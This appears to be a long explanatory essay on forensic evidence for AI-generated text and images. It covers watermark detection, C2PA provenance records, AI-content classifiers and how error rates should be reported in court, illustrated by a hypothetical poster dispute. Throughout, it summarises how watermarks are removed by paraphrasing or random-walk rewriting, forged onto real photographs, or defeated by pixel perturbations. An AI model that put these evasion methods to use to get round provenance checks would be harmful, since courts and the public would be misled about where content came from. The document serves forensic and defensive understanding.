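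Tamim and Khan devised the Forensic Readiness Score, which awards up to 5 points on each of 12 criteria, such as robustness, peer review, known error rate and documentation. To count as conditionally ready, a method needs 40 points and must pass three gates: its error rates must be documented and open to independent calculation, its results must be repeatable, and rewriting must raise its detection score in fewer than 20 per cent of cases. The fixed list passed all three gates and got exactly 40 points, although it missed the most marked texts and lost every mark it had found. Tamim and Khan present this as a finding about the limits of point scores. The fixed list could score this well because the first gate requires error rates to be documented but doesn't limit how high they can be, and because a method can earn 20 points for accessibility, efficiency, documentation and independence even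 if its detector never works.

All three methods met the Daubert factors of testability and peer review but failed on error rate and standards. They partly met the general acceptance factor, because researchers accept them but forensic practitioners don't yet.

### Fifty tokens and twenty detected texts

The miss rates on unedited text are much higher than in other work. Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 99.4 per cent of marked passages at the same threshold, and WaterPark's detectors caught over 99 per cent of marked texts from Qwen2.5 14B for all three methods, though at a more lenient threshold. The most likely explanation is passage length. Kirchenbauer's passages had 200 tokens, four times as many. In WaterPark's length test on OPT, most methods came close to full detection only above about 100 tokens.

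Short texts also make rewriting look more destructive. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and 52 per cent of a marked text's tokens are green. With 50 tokens, z is 4.4, just over the threshold of 4. If rewriting removes half of the excess green tokens, z falls to 2.2 and the detector misses the mark. With 200 tokens and the same share of green tokens, z starts at 8.8 and falls to 4.4, so the detector still finds it. Tamim and Khan say that future work needs longer texts.

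Of the 846 rewrites, only 200 were of texts in which the detector had originally found the watermark, and those came from at most 20 texts. Fifteen rewrites of one text aren't independent trials, because a text that barely passes the threshold will probably fail after any of them. Counted by text, the green-list watermark survived in none of 9 texts, which is compatible with a true survival rate as high as 28 per cent. For the fixed list, with 5 detected texts, the true rate could be as high as 45 per cent.

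The SynthID-Text results need even more caution. The researchers used an open-source implementation and say they can't draw conclusions about Google's own system. Their detector classified scores above 0.53 as marked, scores below 0.47 as unmarked and those in between as uncertain. It classified 24 of the 30 unedited marked texts as uncertain, and about 56 of the 58 rewrites counted as losing the mark had moved from detected to uncertain. The researchers also report that shifting the threshold by 10 per cent changed 93.6 per cent of the verdicts. But they put the detector's usable scores between 0.487 and 0.558, so a shift of that size (0.05 on a threshold of 0.5) crosses most of the range.

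The 5.4 per cent false positive rate would matter most in court, if it held up. At that rate, and with 6 of 30 marked texts detected, a detection has a likelihood ratio of only about 4. One of the flagged controls was a standard typing-test sentence, and a single sentence is far too short for this kind of test. Choosing the threshold from known unmarked texts of the same length, much as Google's researchers do with pictures, would probably have lowered the false positive rate, but it would also have raised the number of misses.

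A detector's result on an exhibit still stands after someone paraphrases the exhibit, because the paraphrase is a different text. Tamim and Khan overlook this in their opening example, where a defence lawyer discredits the prosecution's exhibit by paraphrasing it and showing that the new version has no mark. Paraphrasing matters when the disputed text itself may have been paraphrased, because then a missing mark proves little. Tamim and Khan's complaint that nobody can give a judge a stable error rate is stronger, and the differences WaterPark found between models support it.

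### Pictures after cropping, reposting and AI editing

Google's researchers distinguish robustness to everyday changes, such as compression, from security against attackers. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, against other image watermarks, with every detector set to a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. SynthID-O missed the fewest marked pictures on average across many kinds of edit, and human raters noticed the least damage from it.

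That result may not apply to a photograph of Marlow's poster. The researchers set the range of each edit by hand, judging where a picture would start to look heavily tampered with. An average can also hide a poor result on one kind of edit, and SynthID-O is not the version Google uses to mark its own pictures. Gowal and colleagues mention query limits as one way to protect a detector from attackers, but those limits also make it hard for outsiders to run the missing test.

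In July 2026, Reuters reported an independent test of Content Seal, the invisible mark that Meta's Muse Image adds to its pictures (Vyas and Davis, 2026, *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*). Reuters generated 40 pictures, and Meta's detector recognised all of them. After Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size, the detector missed 55 per cent. With only 40 pictures, the true miss rate for such crops could be anywhere from about 40 to 70 per cent. Meta's website said that the tool could identify cropped pictures, but Meta told Reuters that the tool was a preview and that a heavy crop may destroy the signal.

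*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) used OpenAI's checker to look for SynthID marks in pictures that people had shared on X. The checker found the mark in none of the non-AI pictures and in 36 of the 200 made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, or 18 per cent. That rate is misleading, because none of the 145 AI pictures posted before 25 April 2026 had a mark, while 36 of the 55 posted from that day on did, or 65 per cent. OpenAI was evidently introducing the mark at the time, so the other 19 may never have had one. The dates could help Marlow, because if the expert found OpenAI's mark in a file supposedly unchanged since October 2023, somebody would have to explain how it got there.

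AI editing can remove a watermark by accident. Many editing tools add noise to the whole picture and then rebuild it, even if the user wants to change only the sky, and the rebuilding can weaken or erase a faint watermark. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review, therefore treats surviving compression, content edits and regeneration as three separate properties. Researchers have also deliberately removed watermarks added by deployed systems, and *Beyond Generation* (2026) cites work in which even basic alterations weakened SynthID's signal.

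### The impossibility result

Better design may fix some of these weaknesses, but a theoretical result suggests that it can't fix all of them. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved it in *Watermarks in the Sand*, a 2023 paper that both Liang and colleagues and Tamim and Khan cite. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without noticeably lowering the quality of the output. They proved that no strong watermark exists under two assumptions:

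- The attacker can judge whether an altered output is still a good answer to the original prompt.
- The attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality often enough, and a series of such changes can lead from one good answer to practically any other.

If an attacker makes a long series of random changes to a watermarked text and undoes each one that lowers its quality, the text eventually becomes close to a random pick from all the good answers to the prompt. A detector with a low false positive rate can flag only a tiny share of those answers, since otherwise it would also flag good answers that never had a watermark. It will therefore almost certainly miss the edited text. The argument holds even if the attacker doesn't have the key or know which watermark the company uses.

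The second assumption is more doubtful. Where a prompt has only a few good answers, small changes may not lead from one to another, although such text leaves little room for a watermark anyway. The attack can also be slow. Zhang and colleagues used up to 300 rounds of rewriting, whereas WaterPark stopped at 5. The attacker also ends up with a good answer that may differ from the one he started with, which would suit a student who needs any passable essay but not a shop that has already advertised a particular poster.

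The theorem concerns removal only, so it gives no reason to distrust a detected mark.

### The case for an imperfect mark

Gowal and colleagues concede that perfect security is impossible and say they tried to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as possible. Sarah Barrington, who researches AI at the University of California, Berkeley, told Reuters that catching only 90 per cent of cases would still be "a great leap from 0". For example, the watermark on the fake hospital picture of Mitch McConnell survived screenshots and sharing across several platforms, according to The Next Web. Whoever made the picture either didn't know about the mark or didn't bother to remove it. Tamim and Khan accept that watermarks may be useful for platform filtering or a company's internal audits, where their courtroom standard is the wrong one.

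This is a good argument for platforms, which deal with millions of careless users. In a lawsuit, its strength depends on whether anyone had a reason to remove the mark. The freelancer had a motive to hide AI use from the shop if he was selling the picture as hand-painted, but he may never have heard of watermarks. If the poster went online long before Marlow complained, deliberate removal is less likely, and a missing mark is slightly stronger evidence.

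A platform that catches 90 per cent of fakes is better off than one that catches none, but that argument covers only missed marks. A forged mark can make a court reach the wrong decision about a genuine painting.

### Forged marks

*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, separates forgeries that transfer a watermark onto an existing picture from those that produce a new picture carrying a copied watermark. *Reject and Report* (2026) reports that a forger can do either with one watermarked picture and a substitute model, and shows a watermark forged onto a real photograph from a US military image library. The company that owns the watermark normally doesn't know about such forgeries. The paper proposes a watermark whose detector reveals them, so the company can investigate or change its keys.

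These experiments tested research watermarks that a generator embeds while it creates a picture. SynthID-Image adds its watermark to a finished picture, so the experiments don't show that Google's watermark can be forged in the same way. Gowal and colleagues do list forgery among the attacks they have to defend against.

Defences against forgery can work well in tests. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) describes a method in which the company picks one of several secret keys at random for each output, and its detector accepts an item only if exactly one key matches. A forger who learns the mark from many outputs tends to blend several keys, so more than one matches and the detector rejects the forgery. With four keys, the success rate for forging a mark onto harmful text fell from as high as 87 per cent to as low as 1 per cent. In a preliminary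 study of images, it fell from 100 to 2 per cent. An attacker who could tell which outputs shared a key might still succeed.

Even a small chance of forgery can matter more than the detector's error rate. In the rough figures used earlier for posters, the detector flagged 24 per cent of AI-made posters and 0.1 per cent of hand-painted ones, a likelihood ratio of 240. Suppose someone had planted a mark in 2 per cent of disputes over hand-painted posters. The detector would then flag about 2.1 per cent of hand-painted posters, and the ratio would drop to about 11. Nobody knows how often people plant marks, so an expert who quotes 240 should say that the figure assumes nobody tampered with the file.

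On 21 October, two weeks after Google opened its detector to the public, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had described five pictures shared by politicians as made or edited with AI. The people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the tool after the investigation. Part of the explanation may be that AI editing tools add marks to real photographs, but the detector may also have been faulty, or the denials mistaken or untruthful. A false positive rate can't be calculated from these five cases, because nobody knows how many genuine pictures the detector had handled correctly.

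Marlow's expert can test a copy that came straight from the freelancer or the shop. If that copy also has the mark, it will be much harder to claim that the mark was planted. If only Marlow's copy has it, the shop will have a good argument that it was added later. The expert can also ask the generator's company whether it has a record of producing the picture.

### Marks inherited from another model

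A company's watermark can appear in text that its model didn't write, even if nobody forged it. Developers often train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. If the stronger model's watermark makes certain words more likely to follow certain others, the new model may learn the same pattern, and a detector may then find the mark in its text. Tamim and Khan cite research on this effect but did not test it themselves. They conclude that a detected mark could come from the original model, from distillation or from a forgery. Distillation can also remove the mark, so a text without it may still come from a model trained on marked text.

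Suppose Anthropic's detector finds Claude's mark in the unauthorised sequel to Marlow's novel. The mark could be inherited, meaning that another company's model wrote the sequel after training on Claude's outputs. If Marlow only wants to prove that an AI system wrote the sequel, an inherited mark is nearly as good as a direct one, but it is a serious problem if she wants to sue Anthropic over what Claude wrote. A faint mark wouldn't show that another model wrote the text, because a text that Claude wrote and a person then reworded would have a faint mark too. She would need other evidence, such as the website owner's account records or drafts that show which chatbot he used.

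## Signed records of origin and AI-content classifiers

The shop's best evidence is the record in the freelancer's file, which lists a drawing program and a date in October 2023, before Marlow's heron book came out. If the record follows C2PA, a standard from an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and OpenAI, Marlow's expert can check it in minutes. Companies usually call these records Content Credentials in public.

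### How a record attaches to a file

A program that supports the standard builds the record when the user exports a picture:

1. It writes statements about the picture, such as which program or camera made it, when, what edits followed, and whether a generative model produced any of it. If the user started from a file with its own record, the program can copy that record in.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the file, leaving out the space where the record will go, and adds that hash as another statement.
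3. It hashes every statement and puts the hashes in one list.
4. It signs the list with a private key, a secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it.
5. It adds a certificate, in which an outside body confirms who owns the public key.

If the freelancer changes the date in a finished record, the hash of that statement no longer matches the list. He can change the list to match, but then the signature fails, and he can't make a new one without the private key. Changing one pixel has the same effect, because the file's hash is one of the signed statements.

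The signing key usually belongs to the maker of the software or camera. Google's help page explains that "Info by Google LLC" in the Gemini app refers to the signer. The certificate in the freelancer's file would probably identify the drawing program's maker, but not the person using the program.

### Checking the freelancer's file

The expert works on a copy that came straight from the freelancer. Her software looks for a record, recomputes the hashes, checks the signature, and compares the certificate with a trust list of bodies whose certificates the checker accepts. The check can end in four main ways.

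| Outcome | What the software found | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Everything matches and the signer is trusted | The holder of a known key signed these statements about exactly these bytes |
| Altered | A hash or the signature doesn't match | Something changed after signing, perhaps only a crop in an old program |
| Unknown signer | Everything matches, but the certificate doesn't lead to the trust list | Nothing has changed since signing, but the signer could be anyone, because people can make their own certificates |
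| No record | Nothing to check | Almost nothing, since many genuine files never had one |

A simple tool may fail to distinguish these outcomes. Google's help page lists several reasons why Gemini might call a record invalid, including tampering, a bug in the program that wrote it, and a product missing from C2PA's list of approved ones. Gemini also supports only version 2.2 of the standard and later. C2PA published that version in 2025, so Gemini would not accept a genuine record from October 2023. If Marlow's lawyer showed the jury the word "invalid" without explaining this, the shop could fairly call it misleading. However, if a record dated October 2023 used features that C2PA introduced in 2025, the freelancer would have to explain the discrepancy.

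The date needs its own check because a program may copy it from the computer's clock, which the freelancer could have set back. Many programs also send a hash to an independent timestamping service, which signs it together with the time. If the record has a trusted timestamp from October 2023, the shop has strong evidence that the picture existed before the book came out, even if every other statement in the record is false. Marlow would then need another way to prove access, such as sketches she had posted online. The timestamp wouldn't help the shop against the AI-origin claim, because image generators were already widely available in 2023.

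### Valid signatures on false statements

A valid record doesn't prove that its statements are true or that a photographed scene was real. For example, someone can display a generated picture on a good screen and photograph it with a camera that signs its pictures. The record will correctly state that the camera took the photograph. Sony's cameras record depth information to help expose this trick.

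In August 2025, Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera. Within weeks, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera could sign a wrong record of a picture's origin. Its multiple-exposure mode would combine a new frame with a picture already on the memory card and sign the result as its own, even if the earlier picture came from a camera without C2PA. An almost black new frame left the old picture practically unchanged. He later got a signature for an AI-generated picture.

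The fault was in the camera's software, which signed a statement without checking that it was true; the mathematics worked correctly. Nikon suspended its authentication service in September 2025 and revoked all the certificates it had issued, including those that honest photographers relied on for genuine pictures. An expert should therefore check whether a certificate has been revoked and report the date of the check. A signature shown as valid on a printout from August 2025 could have failed a check a month later.

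### Reconnecting a file to a lost record

Many files lose their signed records before they reach a court, because platforms commonly recompress uploaded pictures and discard the attached data. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a video from OpenAI's Sora generator to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that AI had made it. If a platform kept the record but recompressed the picture, the new bytes wouldn't match the signed hash, so the platform would have to sign a new record that includes the old one.

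The C2PA standard allows a second, looser link for copies that have lost their record. The signer can hide an identifier in the picture as a watermark and keep a copy of the record online under that identifier. Someone who finds a stripped copy can then read the watermark and fetch the record. Or the signer can store a fingerprint of the picture, such as a perceptual hash, and software can search for the stored fingerprint closest to the stripped copy's. A signer who uses both should compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark, because in the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, a watermark alone often moved one standard hash past its match threshold.

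A recovered record is weaker evidence than an attached one. The cryptographic hash can't match the changed copy, so the link is only as reliable as the watermark or fingerprint. If a forger transfers a watermark to another picture, the lookup will fetch the wrong record. Signed records often include a small preview of the original, which the expert can compare with the picture she has. She also needs a checker that looks for records online. Gemini doesn't read records stored away from the file, so it could miss one that still exists.

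Digital forensics researcher Hany Farid has suggested that AI companies store a fingerprint of every picture they generate, along with when and for whom it was made. A court could then ask a company "Is this one of yours?", as Government Technology reports. For Marlow, a confirmed match would be more useful than a watermark because it could lead to the freelancer's account. But the freelancer may have run an open-weight generator on his own computer, in which case no company would have a fingerprint of the picture.

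### How image classifiers work

A file with neither a mark nor a record of origin can be judged only by its appearance. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (October 2026) sorts image classifiers into three families. The first looks for low-level traces, such as unusual frequency patterns or missing camera-sensor noise. The second uses a small classifier trained on a large pretrained model's embeddings of images whose origin is known. The third reconstructs the image with part of a generator and measures how closely the copy matches, because generated images can usually be reconstructed more accurately than real ones.

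Marlow's poster is hard to judge with these methods. A picture painted on a tablet has no sensor noise, so a classifier that looks for it could wrongly flag the picture as AI-made. A photograph of the printed poster has sensor noise from the phone's camera, even if AI made the poster.

### Accuracy on new generators

The October study tested 20 detectors on ten generators released between December 2022 and May 2026. For each generator, the researchers took the best of the detectors that already existed when it came out. The best accuracy was 99.5 per cent on the 2022 generators and 76 per cent on the 2026 ones. Most of the other detectors were close to 50 per cent on the newest generators, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy probably fell partly because the detectors had never seen these generators and partly because the generators had improved.

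If a detector errs equally often on real and generated pictures, its likelihood ratio is about 200 at 99.5 per cent accuracy and about 3 at 76 per cent. At 76 per cent, it would also wrongly flag nearly a quarter of genuine pictures. Small deliberate changes to the pixels reduced accuracy much further, to below 2 per cent for all 20 detectors.

Detectors also do worse on fakes that people have shared online. Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) tested open-source detectors on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a benchmark that includes fakes circulated in 2024. The detectors scored 45 per cent lower for images than on earlier benchmarks, and 50 per cent lower for video, on a standard measure of how well they separate real from fake.

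General-purpose models that take pictures as input can also act as classifiers. *Beyond Generation* (October 2026) tested six of them on portraits, using 350 generated pictures and 50 real photographs. When shown one real and one generated picture and asked to choose the fake, GPT-5.2 averaged 82.5 per cent, and it reached 97.9 per cent on the generators that were easiest for it to detect. A court's task is much harder, because Marlow has no second picture that is known to be real. With only 50 real photographs, even a model that flagged none of them by mistake could have an actual false positive rate of nearly 6 per cent. Tests on photographs of faces also don't show how often the models would flag a real watercolour.

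The same study found that Gemini was 10 per cent less accurate on pictures with an invisible SynthID watermark than on clean ones. The researchers suggest that the watermark may remove some of the flaws the model relies on to detect AI images. If they are right, watermarking can make this other method of detection less accurate.

### Classifiers for text

Most text classifiers work in one of two ways. Some measure perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under a language model, on the theory that human writing is less predictable than chatbot output. Others are neural networks trained on large collections of human and AI writing.

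Detectors that rely on perplexity can mistake predictable human writing for AI output. People who write in a second language often use common words and simple constructions, which a model predicts easily. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) reports an average false positive rate of about 61 per cent for seven detectors on 91 essays from an English proficiency test. Memorised text also has low perplexity, so if a chatbot has memorised Marlow's novel, a detector of this kind could classify her book as AI-written.

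Trained classifiers have improved a lot since then. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one across several kinds of writing, and the commercial detectors did better. One of them, Pangram, almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse, even on passages under 50 words and on text that other software had reworded to sound human. It was the only detector that could keep its false positive rate to 0.5 per cent without missing much AI text.

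Pangram's developers train it on pairs, matching each human text with an AI text of similar length on the same subject, so that it can't tell them apart by subject. They then search for human texts that it wrongly flags and retrain it with those included. Marlow's expert could check for similar errors by running the detector on sequels and fan fiction written before chatbots existed. Even if the detector did well, a single score can't easily distinguish text a chatbot wrote alone from a draft that a person wrote and had a chatbot polish, as many people do.

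### Certifying real pictures instead

The October study argues that a classifier for images can't be fully reliable, because a good enough generator could produce exactly the same picture as a camera. Its own detector therefore tries to certify that some pictures are real, and gives no verdict on the rest. (This has nothing to do with written certification under Rule 902.) It tests a suspect picture against each of several known generators:

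1. It runs the generator backwards, with a caption of the picture, to find the random noise the generator would have started from.
2. It runs the generator forwards from that noise to rebuild the picture.
3. It compares the two pictures using pixel differences, SSIM, LPIPS and CLIP, and combines the results into a score from 0 to 1. A faithful copy gets a low score.
4. It certifies the picture only if the score reaches the threshold for every generator. Otherwise it outputs the copy, so that anyone can see how closely a generator can imitate the picture.

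The researchers set each threshold so that at most 1 per cent of the generated pictures used for calibration would get a certificate. A classifier's false positive rate measures the opposite error, real pictures wrongly flagged as AI. Most of the 20 ordinary detectors became almost useless under the same limit. One that had been 93 per cent accurate then recognised almost none of the real pictures.

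The method also resisted attackers who made small changes to the pixels. For one generator, allowing for such changes raised the threshold only from 0.0365 to 0.038. An attacker generated 100 pictures, kept the most promising one and spent about 20 minutes altering it, which raised its score from 0.0148 to 0.0154, still far too low for a certificate.

But the error limit covers only generators that the researchers can run backwards, which requires access to a model's internal parameters. They assume that the most capable generators are publicly available, which is doubtful because their own benchmark includes OpenAI's GPT Image-2, a closed model. A picture from a closed generator could receive a certificate, and nobody would know how often that happens.

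The method can also certify far fewer pictures against newer generators. Of 3,000 pictures from Reddit, 1,116 (37.2 per cent) resisted reconstruction by a 2022 generator, but only between 55 and 79 resisted generators from 2024. If 1 per cent of generated pictures also pass, a certificate against the 2022 generator multiplies the odds that a picture is real by about 37, while one against the 2024 generators multiplies them by between 1.8 and 2.6. Lacking a certificate against the 2024 generators would hardly count against the freelancer, since more than 97 per cent of the Reddit pictures would not get one either.

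### OpenAI and Meta before the evidence committee

Shira Anderson, a lawyer at OpenAI, told the federal evidence committee in October 2026 that she expected no scientific method for detecting AI images. Devin Norder, a director of product management at Meta, also told the committee that people can't distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material, and that making such output now takes little money or time.

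Press coverage, such as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026), presented Anderson's and Norder's statements as a warning to the courts. Brinsa points out that both speakers work on labelling. Anderson works with the coalition behind C2PA, and Norder has worked on Content Credentials and on how well Meta's watermarks survive handling and attack. They are well placed to know how well detection is working, but they also have an interest in labelling, because if classifiers fail, courts will rely more on records and marks that companies like theirs control. That would put freelancers at a disadvantage if they use cheap drawing programs that don't sign files.

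The October study supports Anderson on the trend, although 76 per cent accuracy is still well above guessing. Norder's claim is too broad, at least for faces. Yildirim's *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (2026) reports that researchers at the Australian National University trained people to recognise AI-generated faces by six characteristics, in some cases with "near-perfect accuracy". Untrained jurors won't have that skill, and it may stop working as generators improve. Even Farid, who sat on the same panel, now doubts his own ability to spot fakes, according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026).

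### How detector developers answer

Developers mostly accept that detectors go out of date, and respond by updating them. "AI in the lab is not AI in the wild," says Roca, who works on a benchmark for detectors, in Biometric Update's *New Reality Defender Ethics Committee not mere theater, says CEO*. His team plans to add new fakes and new ways of fooling detectors to the benchmark every spring and fall. Some developers try to prepare detectors for fakes that don't exist yet. PROBE alters a generator's internal workings to produce pictures that fool the detector, then trains the detector on them. Another detector, D3, compares each picture with a distorted copy of itself, and was the best of the 20 detectors on the newest generators.

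Another approach, from Farid's work, is to look for physical impossibilities. In a photograph, the edges of a straight corridor should meet at a single vanishing point, and lines from objects through their shadows should lead back to one light source. An expert can draw those lines on the exhibit for the jury to see, which isn't possible with a neural network's score. This method won't help with Marlow's poster, because a painter can tilt a horizon and put shadows anywhere.

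The fall from 99.5 to 76 per cent applies to detectors tested on generators they had never seen, and an expert in a lawsuit may be able to avoid it. The poster went on sale on a known date, so only generators available by then could have made it, and by the time of a trial developers may have trained newer detectors on all of them. Marlow's expert can choose one of those detectors, run it on her 5,000 unrelated heron pictures and on herons from each candidate generator, and report both error rates. If she has only a photograph of the poster, she would first have to print all of these test pictures and photograph the prints.

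## Turning a score into an error rate and reporting it

Marlow's expert has several ways to score the poster, but a jury can't do much with "9 bits" or "0.88" until somebody has measured how often the method gives such a score by accident. For decades, forensic examiners who hadn't made that measurement told juries that bite marks, hairs and fingerprints matched, and their testimony helped convict innocent people.

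### Methods that courts trusted before anyone tested them

Dentists gave bite-mark comparisons a similarity score by counting the points on which a suspect's teeth resembled a mark on a victim's skin. According to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), experts testified to as few as 8 points and as many as 52. The American Board of Forensic Odontology published a scoring system in the 1980s, but the committee behind it soon asked dentists not to rely on exact counts in court without further research. Nobody knew how many points an unrelated person's teeth would share with a bruise by chance. In Arizona, two dental experts attributed a bite on a murder victim to Ray Krone, whom DNA testing later cleared.

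When FBI researchers used DNA to check 80 pairs of hairs that examiners had associated under a microscope, 9 pairs turned out to come from different people. About 11 per cent of the declared matches were therefore wrong. This isn't a false positive rate, because it also depends on how many of the pairs examined came from one person. Santae Tribble spent more than 20 years in prison after an FBI analyst linked him to a hair from a stocking mask. DNA testing showed that none of the 13 hairs in the case was his and that one came from a dog. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report to President Obama from his council of science advisers, describes his case.

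A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million because the Bureau knew of one mistake among 11 million identifications, but he had counted only the mistakes that had come to light. A company makes the same error when it cites how few complaints it has received about its AI detector as evidence that the detector is accurate.

In 2009 the National Research Council concluded that nuclear DNA analysis was the only forensic method rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. PCAST later accepted fingerprint comparison too, because two well-designed studies had measured its errors. Examiners wrongly declared a match about once in 604 comparisons in an FBI study and once in 24 in a Miami-Dade police study. Mock jurors in an online experiment had guessed that such errors happen once in 5.5 million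 comparisons.

Practice has changed unevenly since then. The US Justice Department bars its fingerprint examiners from claiming a zero error rate or a match "to the exclusion of all other sources", but still lets them report a "source identification". The board of forensic dentists no longer supports naming the biter when the pool of suspects is open. In 2023 Maryland's highest court let a firearms examiner testify only that marks on bullets were consistent or inconsistent with a particular gun. Most courts still admit fingerprint testimony without such limits.

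Prosecutors and the Justice Department disputed PCAST's standards. The National District Attorneys Association argued that methods based on experience don't need validation studies. PCAST (2017) replied in an addendum that none of its critics had offered another way to show that a subjective method works. Tamim and Khan fear that this history will repeat with watermarks, because governments have written them into law before anyone has validated them as evidence.

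### Fixing the plan before looking at the poster

Marlow's expert can avoid most of these mistakes by working in a set order:

1. State the claim and the rival explanation.
2. Choose the method and the threshold before looking at the disputed item.
3. Pick a reference population that resembles the case.
4. Run a validation study on items whose true status is known.
5. Report the result with its error rates, including whatever went wrong.

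The claim is that the freelancer copied Marlow's page, and the rival explanation is that he painted a similar heron independently. Writing down the rival explanation matters because it determines the reference population. If the shop instead attributes the similarity to a shared stock photograph, the expert would need pairs of pictures that different artists painted from the same photograph.

Next, she writes a short protocol that specifies the software and its version, the threshold, and how she will straighten and crop each picture. She dates it and sends it to the shop's lawyer before making the comparison. If she has already seen the poster's score, a colleague who hasn't seen it should set the threshold.

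The protocol also limits her to the methods it names. If she tried five independent methods, each with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, at least one would flag an innocent picture nearly 5 per cent of the time.

The Miami-Dade study shows why the plan shouldn't change once the results are in. 35 of its errors looked to the researchers like clerical slips, and removing them lowered the error rate from 1 in 24 to 1 in 146. PCAST thought it improper to remove them afterwards. Marlow's expert would be similarly tempted to remove a false match that seemed to come from a badly scanned picture.

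Manual steps need similar protection. FBI scientists found that fingerprint examiners typically change the features they have marked on a crime-scene print once they compare it with a print that seems to match. Cutting the heron out of a photograph of the poster involves similar judgment, so somebody who has never seen Marlow's page should do it.

### Testing the method on known answers

PCAST asks for test samples of the same quality as the evidence, since an error rate for clean, complete fingerprints isn't relevant to smudged ones. The reference population also has to include hard cases. In a study of 125 fingerprint agencies, examiners compared two pairs of very similar prints from different people. The false positive rates were 15.9 and 28.1 per cent, far above the FBI study's 0.17 per cent. Two pairs are too few to give a general rate, but they show how much the difficulty of the test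 matters. The 5,000 heron pictures should therefore include pale watercolours with tilted horizons, and the expert could invite the shop to add lookalikes.

To keep the test blind, a colleague mixes the known copies with the unrelated pictures, gives the files random names and keeps the key. The expert processes every file and records the results before the two of them open the key. PCAST also wants people with no stake in the outcome to run or oversee such studies, and several separate groups to reach similar results. An expert in a lawsuit can seldom arrange either, but she can at least give the shop's expert the pictures and the code so that he can repeat the test.

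The test also needs enough pictures. Suppose the software flags none of 300 negative controls. If its false positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5 per cent when p is 0.99 per cent, so the true rate could still be about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of controls gives nearly the same rate, except in very small tests.

| Controls tested, none flagged | The false positive rate could still be as high as |
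|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Accepted formulas give limits from 1.9 to 3.2 per cent for 100 controls, so the expert should name the formula she used.

When the software flags some controls, the same reasoning gives an estimate and an upper limit. With 15 flags among 5,000 control herons, these are 0.3 per cent and 0.46 per cent. PCAST wants juries to hear the upper limit. A blog post, *PCAST recommends more forensic science* (2016), objects that a two-sided interval also includes lower rates, which are equally consistent with the data. The expert can answer this by reporting the estimate with a two-sided range, here about 0.17 to 0.49 per cent.

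A small test can't confirm a very low false-positive rate, even if it produces no false positives. Tamim and Khan's green-list detector flagged none of the 237 controls, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to 1.6 per cent. Confirming the theoretical rate of about 3 in 100,000 would take about 100,000 independent controls with none flagged.

Counting inconclusive results can also make an error rate look too low. PCAST describes a method that returns 990 inconclusive results and 10 false positives in 1,000 tests. An expert could report a 1 per cent false positive rate, although every conclusive result was wrong. PCAST therefore calculates the rate from conclusive results only. For a watermark detector that can answer "uncertain", the expert should report how many marked and unmarked items received each answer, so that either side can calculate the rate this way.

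### From error rates to the strength of a match

Suppose a method detects 90 per cent of copies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of unrelated pictures. The likelihood ratio of a flag is

0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90

so a flag is 90 times as probable if the poster is a copy as it is if the poster is not. This doesn't mean that the poster is 90 per cent, or 99 per cent, likely to be a copy. To get a probability of copying, somebody has to start with the odds that held before the test:

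odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

If the other evidence makes copying as likely as not, the odds before the test are 1 to 1. A flag raises them to 90 to 1, a probability of 90 ÷ 91, or 98.9 per cent. If only 1 poster in 1,000 is a copy and nothing else singles this one out, the odds start at 1 to 999 and a flag raises them to 90 to 999, a probability of 90 ÷ 1,089, or 8.3 per cent. Most flags would then be wrong, because among 1,000 posters the software would flag the one copy 90 per cent of the time and about 10 of the others by mistake.

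*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) follows most forensic statisticians in having the expert supply the likelihood ratio and the judge or jury supply the odds before the test. In Marlow's case those odds could be high if the freelancer had downloaded her sketches, but would be very low if a trusted timestamp proved that he had finished the picture before she showed hers to anyone. The expert has no special knowledge of either fact.

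Lawyers often ignore the starting odds, meaning how likely a picture was to be a copy before it was tested. They hear that a method wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent pictures and conclude that a flagged picture has a 99 per cent chance of being a copy. This confuses the chance that an innocent picture is flagged with the chance that a flagged picture is innocent. Such chances can differ widely, just as a heart has a 1 in 13 chance of being a queen while a queen has a 1 in 4 chance of being a heart. In *McDaniel v. Brown* (2010), the US Supreme Court dealt with a case in which both the prosecutor and the government's DNA expert had made this mistake.

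A raw score is even further from a probability, so a cosine similarity of 0.88 doesn't mean "88 per cent likely to be a copy". *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* points out that a court can't use a distance alone to determine whether chance could have produced it.

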